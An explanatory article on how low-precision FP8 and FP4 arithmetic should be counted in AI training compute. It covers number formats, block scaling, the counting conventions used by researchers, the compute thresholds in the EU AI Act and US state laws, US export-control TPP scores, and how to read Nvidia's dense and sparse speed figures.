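# Counting FP8 and FP4 operations in trends of AI training compute

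## Number formats and what a training operation is

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers track its growth because it rises with model size and the amount of training data, and because outsiders can often estimate it even when the developer publishes little else. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format where the binary point can move. Researchers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

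That definition doesn't specify how many bits a number takes up, but on current hardware the speed depends on it. The GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation of AI chips, does matrix arithmetic twice as fast on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on BF16, the 16-bit format usually used to train large models, and four times as fast on 4-bit numbers (FP4). On the GB300 the FP4 multiple is six, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). One chip therefore has three speeds, but a chart of compute growth needs a single figure. If a company switches a three-month run from BF16 to FP4 on the same GB300s and gets the full quoted speedup, it performs six times as many operations. Whether its training compute has grown sixfold depends on whether a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, and deciding that requires knowing what such an operation consists of.

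### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of linear layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of learned numbers, called weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a pass through the model takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix therefore takes 2mkn FLOP, the count used in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

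Counting the multiplication and the addition as 2 FLOP is a convention. Chips usually carry out both in a single instruction, and some profilers (programs that tally operations) record the pair as one FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts two because chip makers do so when they quote peak speeds. Mixing the conventions produces a factor-of-two error, as large as the difference between BF16 and FP8 speed.

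Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how each weight should change to lower the loss, the measure of prediction error. For a linear layer this takes two more matrix multiplications, each the size of the first. One yields the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs in turn, and the other yields the gradient for the weights. Engineers call the three multiplications Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad. At 2 FLOP each they come to 6 per weight per token, which gives the rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used to measure their experiments:

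training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and nearly all of them are weights. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of it in the forward pass. This count is the same whether each weight has 16, 8 or 4 bits.

The rule's largest omission is attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, because the compute it requires grows with the length of the text as well as the number of weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, omitted it as typically under 10% of the total. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for code, derives a figure of 6 × S × d × L FLOP per token for attention, for a text of S tokens and a model of L layers and width d. A transformer of standard proportions has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so attention adds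 S/(12d) of the rule's figure. With a width of 8,192 and texts of 8,192 tokens, it adds 8%. At 131,072 tokens it would add 133%, and the rule would leave out more than half of the arithmetic. The rule also undercounts the hardware's work when software discards intermediate results to save memory and repeats the forward pass to recover them, as the Megatron-LM team's did. The hardware then performs roughly 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the rule's 6.

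For mixture-of-experts models, the count should use only the active parameters, as Epoch AI prescribes in *Estimation*, the documentation of its database. Such a model contains many alternative sub-networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few, so most of its weights are not used for a given token. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active per token, needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high.

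### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has three fields. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits select a point between that power and the next. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, the industry standard for the newer low-precision formats, give the value as

v = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2^m)

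where S, E and M are the contents of the three fields, m is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a constant that makes negative exponents possible. When E is 0 the formula becomes (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × M/2^m, which makes room for zero and for a few very small values. A format's name records the split: E4M3 has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Distinct values from 1 to just below 2 |
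|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

BF16 has the same range as the ordinary 32-bit format (FP32) but a shorter mantissa, so engineers could adopt it without worrying much about overflow. With only eight bits, a format has to trade range against precision. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed two layouts, recommending E4M3 for weights and activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and E5M2 for gradients. Nvidia later used E4M3 throughout the linear layers of the 8-bit baseline it compared with FP4.

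FP4 has an exponent bias of 1. An exponent field of 0 gives 0 and 0.5, a field of 1 gives 1 and 1.5, a field of 2 gives 2 and 3, and a field of 3 gives 4 and 6. FP4 can represent only these eight magnitudes, each with a plus or minus sign. It has no code for infinity or for an invalid result.

### Block scaling, by hand

Weights and gradients do not fit neatly into FP4's range of −6 to 6, so the software divides them by a scale factor before rounding (quantizing) them, and the hardware multiplies the scale back in afterwards. In FP8, one scale for a whole matrix is often enough. In FP4, a single large value would then cause most of the others to round to zero, so each short block of neighbouring numbers gets its own scale.

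MXFP4, the 4-bit format in the MX standard, allows only powers of two as scales. Suppose the row 15, −9.6, 4, 0.4 is one block. The largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude, 15, is 8. The standard's rule divides this by 4, the largest power of two in FP4, to get a scale of 2. Dividing the row by 2 gives 7.5, −4.8, 2 and 0.2. Rounding to the nearest FP4 values gives 6, −4, 2 and 0, with 7.5 clamped to 6 because that is the largest FP4 value. Multiplying by 2 then gives 12, −8, 4 and 0.

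Clamping has caused trouble in training, so Nvidia's engineers usually round the scale up. For a block whose largest magnitude is 15, they divide by 6 to get 2.5, then round up to 4, the next power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, can use a scale of exactly 2.5 because it stores the block scale in E4M3, which has mantissa bits.

| Method | Scale | 15 | −9.6 | 4 | 0.4 | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
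| MXFP4, rule in the standard | 2 | 12 | −8 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| MXFP4, scale rounded up | 4 | 16 | −8 | 4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| NVFP4 | 2.5 | 15 | −10 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.05 |

Every method rounds the smallest number to zero. NVFP4 reproduces the largest number exactly in this example and generally comes close to it, though it can make an individual value less accurate, as it does with the 4.

The blocks also differ in length, with 32 numbers in MXFP4 and 16 in NVFP4, so an outlier in NVFP4 makes the scale worse for fewer neighbours. NVFP4's block scale is finer but has a smaller range, since E4M3 stops at 448, so NVFP4 adds a second scale in FP32 for the whole matrix. If 15 is the largest entry in the matrix, the software first multiplies by 6 × 448/15 = 179.2. The block scale of 2.5 is then stored as 2.5 × 179.2 = 448, the top of the E4M3 range, and the hardware divides by 179.2 at the end. The extra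 scales take little space. By the formula in *MXCode* (2026), a paper on compressing models into these formats, MXFP4 uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5, excluding the scale for the whole matrix.

MXFP8, the 8-bit member of the MX family, also uses blocks of 32 and power-of-two scales, but these scales harm it much less. A power-of-two scale can leave the block's largest value almost a factor of two below the format's maximum. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that this matters more at four bits because E4M3 covers about 18 doublings from its smallest to its largest value, whereas E2M1 covers fewer than four. Losing one doubling out of 18 has little effect, but in FP4 the same loss can leave the values 4 and 6 unused for an entire block.

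The name "FP8" alone does not specify how values are scaled. Micikevicius and colleagues used one scale per matrix when a network needed scaling. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with one scale for each run of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights. A raw count of 8-bit operations does not distinguish between these scaling methods.

### What "trained in FP8" and "trained in FP4" mean

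In a run under either label, most of the computer's memory for the weights and much of its bookkeeping stay in wider formats. The label refers to the inputs of the matrix multiplications. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the arrangement for FP8: Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad all take 8-bit inputs, while the weights that the training algorithm updates, their gradients and the optimizer state remain in higher precision. (Optimizer state means the running averages that the algorithm keeps for each weight in order to size its next step.)

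In Nvidia's FP4 method, the software keeps a master copy of a linear layer's weights in FP32. At each step it makes NVFP4 copies of the weights and the incoming activations. The chip's matrix units multiply these 4-bit numbers, sum the products within each block, apply the two block scales and add the result to a running total in FP32. The layer's output is in BF16 or FP32 and is converted to 4-bit only if another FP4 multiplication needs it. The backward pass treats the gradients in the same way, and the optimizer then updates the master copy. It could not update the 4-bit copy because the format has no values between 1 and 1.5, so an update of 0.001 would be lost to rounding every time.

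This makes the term "4-bit operation" slightly imprecise. Each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and the multiplication has 4-bit operands, but the product is added to a wider sum. The sum's width depends on the chip, because the MX standard lets the manufacturer choose its internal precision. DeepSeek's engineers found it worthwhile to move partial sums into FP32 registers after every 128 elements, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

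Some parts of the model are never run in low precision. DeepSeek kept the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the output head, the gating that assigns tokens to experts, the normalization steps and the attention operators in their original formats. Nvidia exempted a similar list in its FP4 work, along with some linear layers, because training diverged when all the linear layers were in FP4. In a 12-billion-parameter test model, it kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16. For its production model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia ran all three multiplications in NVFP4 but did not use the format for the final 16 of 108 layers, the attention projections, the embeddings and several other components. In the sister models, some of those components run in 8 bits. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that up to 40% of the values in one type of layer became zero under NVFP4, so that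 type was run in MXFP8 instead. A single "FP4 run" thus contains 4-bit, 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and weighting its operations by precision requires knowing the share of each.

Training runs also differ in the number formats they use outside the multiplications. DeepSeek kept its optimizer state in BF16, while Nvidia used FP32. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes FP8-LM, a scheme that goes much further, using 16-bit master weights and 8-bit gradients to cut memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 6. These choices don't change the operation count much, because updating a weight takes far fewer operations than processing the thousands or millions of tokens that pass through it between updates.

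Two practices can be mistaken for low-precision training. Developers often convert a finished model to 8 or 4 bits so that it costs less to run for users, which does not change the compute used to train it. Some experiments only simulate the formats. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded the inputs of each multiplication to values that FP8 can represent, then did the arithmetic in 16-bit formats. Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, likewise emulated the MX formats on existing chips. Such experiments are good evidence of how the rounding affects a model's quality, but they provide no evidence about speed, and the hardware performed no FP8 or FP4 multiplications.

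### Operations, capacity and training value

People use "compute" for three quantities, which low precision affects differently. One is the number of operations in a run, which was 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example. This number depends on the model and its data, not on the chip or number format.

Another is the capacity of a cluster, meaning how many operations its chips could perform in a given time, which depends heavily on the format. A cluster with a BF16 peak of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would complete the example run in 87 days if it achieved 40% of that peak, which is within the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large distributed runs. In FP8 the peak doubles, and the same run would take 43 days if the cluster still achieved 40%. The owner could use the extra capacity for a larger model, more data or an earlier finish, but only the first two would increase the number of operations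 in a run.

A training run's value is how much it improves the model, and two runs with the same number of operations can differ in value. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in MXFP4 and again in NVFP4. By the rule of six, each run took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the chips' quoted speed is the same for both formats. Compared with a BF16 run of the same model, the final loss was about 2.5% worse in MXFP4 and about 1.5% worse in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens, or 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, to match the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion, which is 36% more training. The comparison covers a single model size and comes from Nvidia, which designed NVFP4 and itself calls for tests at other scales, so the 36% difference may not carry over to larger runs.

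## Ways to count an operation, and who uses each

How people count 8-bit and 4-bit operations depends on whether they want to measure a run's arithmetic, a cluster's capacity or a run's value. Most counts follow one of five rules. To compare them, suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 GB300 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip). Nvidia packages GPUs in pairs in the GB200 and GB300, but the figures here are per GPU. The run takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80% of it with 4-bit inputs and the rest in BF16. Each GPU has a BF16 peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an FP4 peak six times as high.

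| Rule | Formula | Result for the example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | sum of n(b) over all formats | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | How much arithmetic did the run involve? |
| Capacity at a fixed 16-bit format | N × P(16) | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | How do clusters of different generations compare on the same kind of work? |
| Capacity at the fastest supported format | N × the largest P(b) | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | What is the most arithmetic the cluster could do? |
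| Operations weighted by bit length | sum of n(b) × b/16 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | How much arithmetic was there, if an operation counts in proportion to the width of its inputs? |
| 16-bit-equivalent compute | the C for which L₁₆(C) equals the run's loss | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if a BF16 run of that size reaches the same loss | How much BF16 training would have produced an equally good model? |

Here n(b) is the number of operations on b-bit numbers, P(b) is one GPU's peak speed in a b-bit format, N is the number of GPUs, and L₁₆(C) is the loss that BF16 training reaches with C operations. The figure in the last row is made up, because a real one would require measuring or predicting a loss.

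Both capacity figures depend only on the hardware, not on the format the owner trains in. Holding the format at 16 bits lets an analyst compare several generations of machines on work they can all do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares clusters this way. But this method rates a GB200 and a GB300 the same, although the GB300 is 50% faster in FP4. Chip makers tend to advertise the speed in the fastest format, which can overstate the gain between generations. From the H100, an Nvidia chip of the generation before Blackwell, to the GB300, the highest figure rises 7.6 times, from 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 to 15,000 trillion in FP4, while the 16-bit speed rises only 2.5 times. The remaining factor of three comes from the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't benefit an owner who trains in BF16.

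To estimate how fast training hardware has improved, Epoch AI uses each chip's speed in the number format of the training run, or in the most likely format if the developer has not disclosed one. A switch from BF16 to FP4 would therefore appear in Epoch's estimates as faster hardware, even if the developer kept the same GPUs.

Of the five rules, only 16-bit-equivalent compute depends on how good the resulting model is. No law or large database appears to use this rule.

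### Raw counts in databases and law

Epoch AI uses the raw count for the training compute in its database. Its policy is to apply no multiplier, even where an operation might be worth more in one format than another, and it gives FP32, BF16 and FP16 (an older 16-bit format) as examples. An FP4 operation gets the same weight as an operation in those formats. For some older models, the relevant arithmetic used whole numbers, and Epoch AI records those integer operations instead.

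Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10²⁵ (quoted in Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a floating-point operation sets no minimum number of bits.

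The European Commission (2025) specified in its July guidelines that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The Commission uses the same count to determine whether a model is general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, with a threshold of about a third of the original model's training compute.

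Under the Commission's count, providers of the largest models must include the compute they spend generating synthetic training data, including samples they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. A provider may well generate that text with an 8-bit or 4-bit copy of a model. Those operations count in full, so low-precision arithmetic can affect a model's legal status even if the training itself is entirely in BF16. For example, generating 5 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Article 51(2). Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the compute for synthetic data that other developers could reuse.

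They gave the same advice on precision as the Commission, and based their guidance on the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends counting every numerical operation the same, whether floating-point or integer, but concedes that the computational workload behind an operation may differ with precision.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no adjustment for number format. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also had no such adjustment. It combined a threshold of 10²⁶ computational operations with a cost test of $100 million. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so a developer near the threshold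 would need to check the amended definition.

If operations in every format count equally, a company can cross one of these thresholds by changing format. In BF16, 10,000 GB300s running for 30 days at 40% of peak perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below California's. If all the arithmetic were in FP4, at 40% of the FP4 peak, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ and exceed both. The extra operations would go into training a larger model or using more data.

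### Bit length in US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, regulates AI chips with a measure that does depend on the format. Its formula for "total processing performance" (TPP) stands in entry 3A090 of the control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted:

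TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-adds per second. Data sheets normally count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the speed they list is 2 × MacTOPS. A chip falls under the entry's strictest heading if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP per unit of chip area. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits.

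The entry's technical notes set the bit length by the widest input to the multiplication, so the wider running total in an FP4 multiplication does not affect it. The notes use dense speeds and, for chips that support several formats, the format with the highest score. The table multiplies each peak speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, by the number of bits.

| GPU | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
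| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | not supported | 15,832 |
| GB200 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |

If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the score is the same in every format. FP4 raises the score only if a chip runs it more than four times as fast as 16-bit operations. The GB200 runs FP4 exactly four times as fast, so its score stays the same. The GB300 runs it six times as fast, which raises its score by 50%.

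So far the extra 50% has not moved the GB300 into a different legal category. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. Both Blackwell chips are far above the TPP limit in any format. The FP4 speed would matter for a smaller chip of the same design. A chip with a BF16 peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and, like the GB300, an FP4 peak six times as high would score 16,000 in BF16 but 24,000 in FP4, which is over the limit.

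The choice of number format also affects totals. The export rules in force in August 2026 require applicants to add up the TPP of all the chips they want to ship, and for some destinations the Bureau of Industry and Security provides for country allocations. A shipment of 1,000 GB300 GPUs uses 60 million TPP, but would use 40 million if TPP were based on the BF16 figure. An allocation of 60 million would then cover 1,500 GPUs.

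Export officials have twice changed whether they count operations on short numbers. Until 2006 they rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", which included operations on short words, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). They dropped this measure because it gave ordinary systems built from cheap microprocessors ratings similar to those of specialised high-end machines. The replacement is an example of the fixed-format rule, with 64 bits in place of 16. It counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, so an AI chip's FP8 and FP4 operations would not count. Officials began counting short formats again for AI chips in 2022, under entry 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the entry's original criteria with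 simpler ones.

TPP is a rating for chips. Applying its weights to a training run gives the fourth rule in the first table, which works badly because the number of bits in the inputs is a poor guide to how much the model learned. A run in BF16 would score four times as high as a run of the same model on the same data entirely in FP4. MXFP4 and NVFP4 would get identical scores, although Nvidia needed 36% more training data with MXFP4 to reach the same loss as with NVFP4.

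### Should every operation count the same?

One argument for counting all operations equally is that outsiders can check the result. They can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its active parameters by its training tokens and by six, without knowing the number format. Adjusting for precision also requires the share of the arithmetic done in each format, and developers often do not publish even the main format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports a search of papers and code for 837 notable models, which identified the training format of 272. The format of many of the best-known recent models could not be identified. Adjusting the counts for all 837 would have meant guessing the format of about two-thirds of them.

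The advantage shrinks when an outsider knows only which chips a developer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help verify a count without seeing proprietary information, but such a company would still need to know the format to choose the right peak speed. The Commission's formula for this method multiplies the number of chips, the time, the "peak theoretical performance" and the utilization, but does not specify which format's peak to use. In one of its examples, 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the BF16 peak, come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If that developer had trained in FP8 at 50% of the FP8 peak, the true count would be twice as high, while the guidelines allow an error of 30%.

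Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI analysis of 23 models with both kinds of estimate, which differed by a factor of about 1.4. A wrong guess about the number format on a GB300 could make the estimates differ by a factor of two or six, which would be easier to notice. Equal counting is therefore verifiable when the parameters and tokens are known, or when the format is known.

Counting operations without adjusting for precision is also simple, although less so than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum excludes operations that a developer repeats to save memory, because they do not make the model more capable, and the Commission excludes them too. Both have therefore already judged which operations add to capability. Someone who accepts that reasoning cannot reject an adjustment for precision merely because it also requires such a judgement. They can argue that the judgement is harder,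 because a repeated operation contributes nothing new, while a 4-bit operation contributes nearly as much as a 16-bit one, or somewhat less, depending on the model and the method.

Counting all operations equally also removes the incentive to lower precision just to stay under a legal threshold. Suppose the EU instead weighted operations by bit length. A developer with a BF16 run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be well over the threshold. By training the same model on the same data entirely in FP4, it could cut its score to 7.5 × 10²⁴ and escape the presumption. If the new model's loss were 1.5% worse, as in Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test, the developer's legal duties would fall far more than the model's quality. A discount based on 16-bit-equivalent compute would be fairer than one based on bits, but a regulator would have to estimate the loss of a BF16 run that never took place.

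Defenders of equal counting can also point to precedent. When developers moved from FP32 to FP16 and BF16, Epoch AI did not discount the new operations, even though the speedup was larger than any FP4 now offers. The V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, about eight times its peak of roughly 16 trillion in FP32. Discounting FP4 while counting BF16 at full weight would make the series inconsistent.

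The practice of counting 16-bit training operations without a discount supports doing the same for a narrower format when its results match those of the wider one. Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues reported in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) that networks trained with 16-bit arithmetic matched the accuracy of FP32 across a range of tasks. If no quality was lost, the raw count and a quality-adjusted count would have agreed. For FP4 the two counts no longer agree exactly, because Nvidia measured a gap in quality. The precedent therefore supports leaving FP8 undiscounted more strongly than it does FP4.

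The same limit applies to the claim that precision hardly matters for capability. The Frontier Model Forum calls the total number of operations the primary driver of capabilities. Erben and colleagues write that models trained with the same FLOP count at different precisions show "only marginal capability differences". Neither gives an example below FP8. Both may also be right about 4-bit training, but the difference between MXFP4 and NVFP4 is a reason to want separate evidence for each method.

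A better defence of the raw count is that it already ignores many other things that make one operation more useful than another. Cleaner data, a better architecture or a better training algorithm can all lower the loss without changing the FLOP count, and researchers usually track these gains separately, as algorithmic progress. They can subtract the harm from rounding to four bits from those gains. On this view, a company that switches to FP4 increases its physical compute sixfold and loses a little algorithmic efficiency, and nobody has to redefine the FLOP. This approach is coherent and suits a chart of how much arithmetic developers perform, but it fails if people read the chart as a measure of capability without also considering algorithmic progress.

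Opponents of equal counting often begin by arguing that a 4-bit product is less exact. For example, 2.4 × 2.4 is 5.76. BF16 stores 2.4 as 2.40625, which gives a product of about 5.79, an error of 0.5%. FP4 with a scale of 1 rounds 2.4 to 2, which gives a product of 4, an error of 31%. The FP4 error in this example comes entirely from rounding the inputs, because 2 × 2 is exactly 4.

The example is correct but a weak basis for a discount, because an analyst can determine the discount only from the result of training, not from the error in one operation. BF16 has 16 fewer mantissa bits than FP32, so the gaps between neighbouring values are 65,536 times as wide, yet nobody concludes that a BF16 operation is nearly worthless. A layer adds up thousands of products, and many of their errors cancel. Nvidia's NVFP4 model was only slightly worse than the BF16 one, even though single products can be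 off by a third.

The critics have a stronger argument about cost. One advantage of compute thresholds, according to Erben and colleagues, is that training compute rises with spending, so the duties fall on the companies with the most resources. Low precision weakens that link. At the same utilization, a company that trains in FP4 on GB300s can reach 10²⁶ operations with a sixth of the chip budget it would need in BF16. Falling chip prices have the same effect, but gradually, and legislators can respond to both by raising the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for updating it as technology develops. Raising the threshold would be easier than giving each format its own weight, but it would also exempt some developers who still train in BF16.

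The most important objection for trends concerns scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. If an analyst fits a scaling law to BF16 runs and then enters the raw count of an FP4 run, the formula will predict a better model than the developer got, provided FP4 makes the loss worse. How much this distorts a trend depends on whether the gap stays the same as runs grow. If every FP4 run were worth, for example, 80% of its raw count in BF16 training, switching to FP4 would put the BF16-equivalent count 20% below the raw count. That one-time drop is small compared with a sixfold gain in speed, and both counts would grow at the same rate afterwards. If the gap widened with more data, the difference between the two counts would increase every year.

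Any such effect would appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI found that early adopters of a new format tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to be adopted by half of new models, and based on that pattern Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard around 2028. For several years, the largest runs in a dataset may use FP8 or FP4 while most of the others still use BF16, and a curve fitted to all of them will mix the effect of scale with the effect of precision.

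## From a chip's quoted speed to its speed in training

Measuring a cluster's capacity, or estimating a run's compute from chip-hours, starts with a peak speed from a data sheet. Nvidia's data sheets mix dense and sparse peaks, which usually differ by a factor of two, the same as the difference between BF16 and FP8. Even the right peak is a poor guide to how much faster a model will train in a narrower format. For the B200, a Blackwell GPU, Nvidia quotes FP4 at four times the BF16 speed, but switching from BF16 to FP4 made training only 1.59 times as fast in Nvidia's own test.

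### The sparsity footnote

A chip's dense speed counts only the operations it carries out. Since the A100 in 2020, Nvidia's AI chips have also had a sparse mode for matrices in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern (on the A100, two of every four neighbouring weights). The chip skips the zeros, but Nvidia still counts the skipped operations, which doubles the quoted speed. Nvidia calls these speeds "effective" in its description of the A100's design. Pretraining normally leaves very few weights at exactly zero, so it runs at the dense speed.

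Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists two BF16 speeds, 312 and 624 trillion FLOP/s, and marks the higher one "with sparsity". For the H100, Nvidia lists only sparse speeds, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, and marks them with an asterisk. *H100*, the University of Tübingen's page about the chips in its cluster, says these speeds are halved without sparsity. The H100's sparse BF16 speed is therefore the same as its dense FP8 speed, and an unlabeled 1,979 in a spreadsheet could be either.

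Blackwell's specifications are harder to read because they mix sparse and dense speeds in one column. For a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs, Nvidia lists FP4 at 1,440 quadrillion FLOP/s sparse and 720 dense, but lists FP8 only at 720 sparse. Comparing the two 720s would suggest that FP4 is no faster than FP8, but with sparsity treated the same way, it is twice as fast. Halving a sparse speed doesn't always give the dense speed either. Nvidia lists a GB300 rack's FP4 speed as 1,440 sparse and 1,080 dense, so halving the sparse figure would understate the dense speed by a third.

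Comparisons between generations can also go wrong when one speed is sparse and the other is dense. Nvidia's page for HGX, its servers with eight GPUs, lists a sparse BF16 speed of 36 quadrillion FLOP/s for Blackwell and a dense speed of 32 quadrillion for Rubin, the next generation. Blackwell's dense speed is 18 quadrillion, so Rubin is 78% faster. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense BF16 speed of 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s for the B200 and a sparse speed of 5 quadrillion for the B300. This makes the B300 appear more than twice as fast, although Nvidia gives the two chips the same BF16 rating in HGX servers.

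Some of Nvidia's headline gains compare a sparse speed with a dense one. The summary in Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* gives Rubin a fivefold speedup over Blackwell in FP4 for inference, which means running a finished model. This divides Rubin's sparse speed of 50 quadrillion FLOP/s by Blackwell's dense speed of 10 quadrillion. For training, where both speeds are dense, the same summary gives a factor of 3.5.

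### Dense speeds by format

The table shows Nvidia's dense peak speed for each GPU, in trillions of FLOP/s. Where Nvidia lists only a sparse speed for BF16 or FP8, the table shows half that speed.

| GPU | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP8 ÷ BF16 | FP4 ÷ BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | not supported | not supported | – | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | not supported | 2 | – |
| B200 (HGX) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2 | 4 |
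| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 4 |
| B300 (HGX) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 2 | 6 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4 | 8.75 |

The hardware analysts at SemiAnalysis list the same dense speeds for the GB200, and their *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that only FP4 got faster in the GB300. Nvidia rates the Blackwell GPUs in HGX servers 10% below those in GB200 and GB300 racks, so knowing only that a developer used "Blackwell" leaves a 10% uncertainty in the GPU's rated speed, in addition to any uncertainty about the number format.

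The Blackwell ratios match those in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, but Rubin's differ. Rubin's FP8 speed is 4.4 times its BF16 speed, so an analyst who assumes that FP8 always doubles the speed would underestimate its FP8 peak by more than half. Under the bit-length formula in the US export rules, Rubin would score 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 or FP4.

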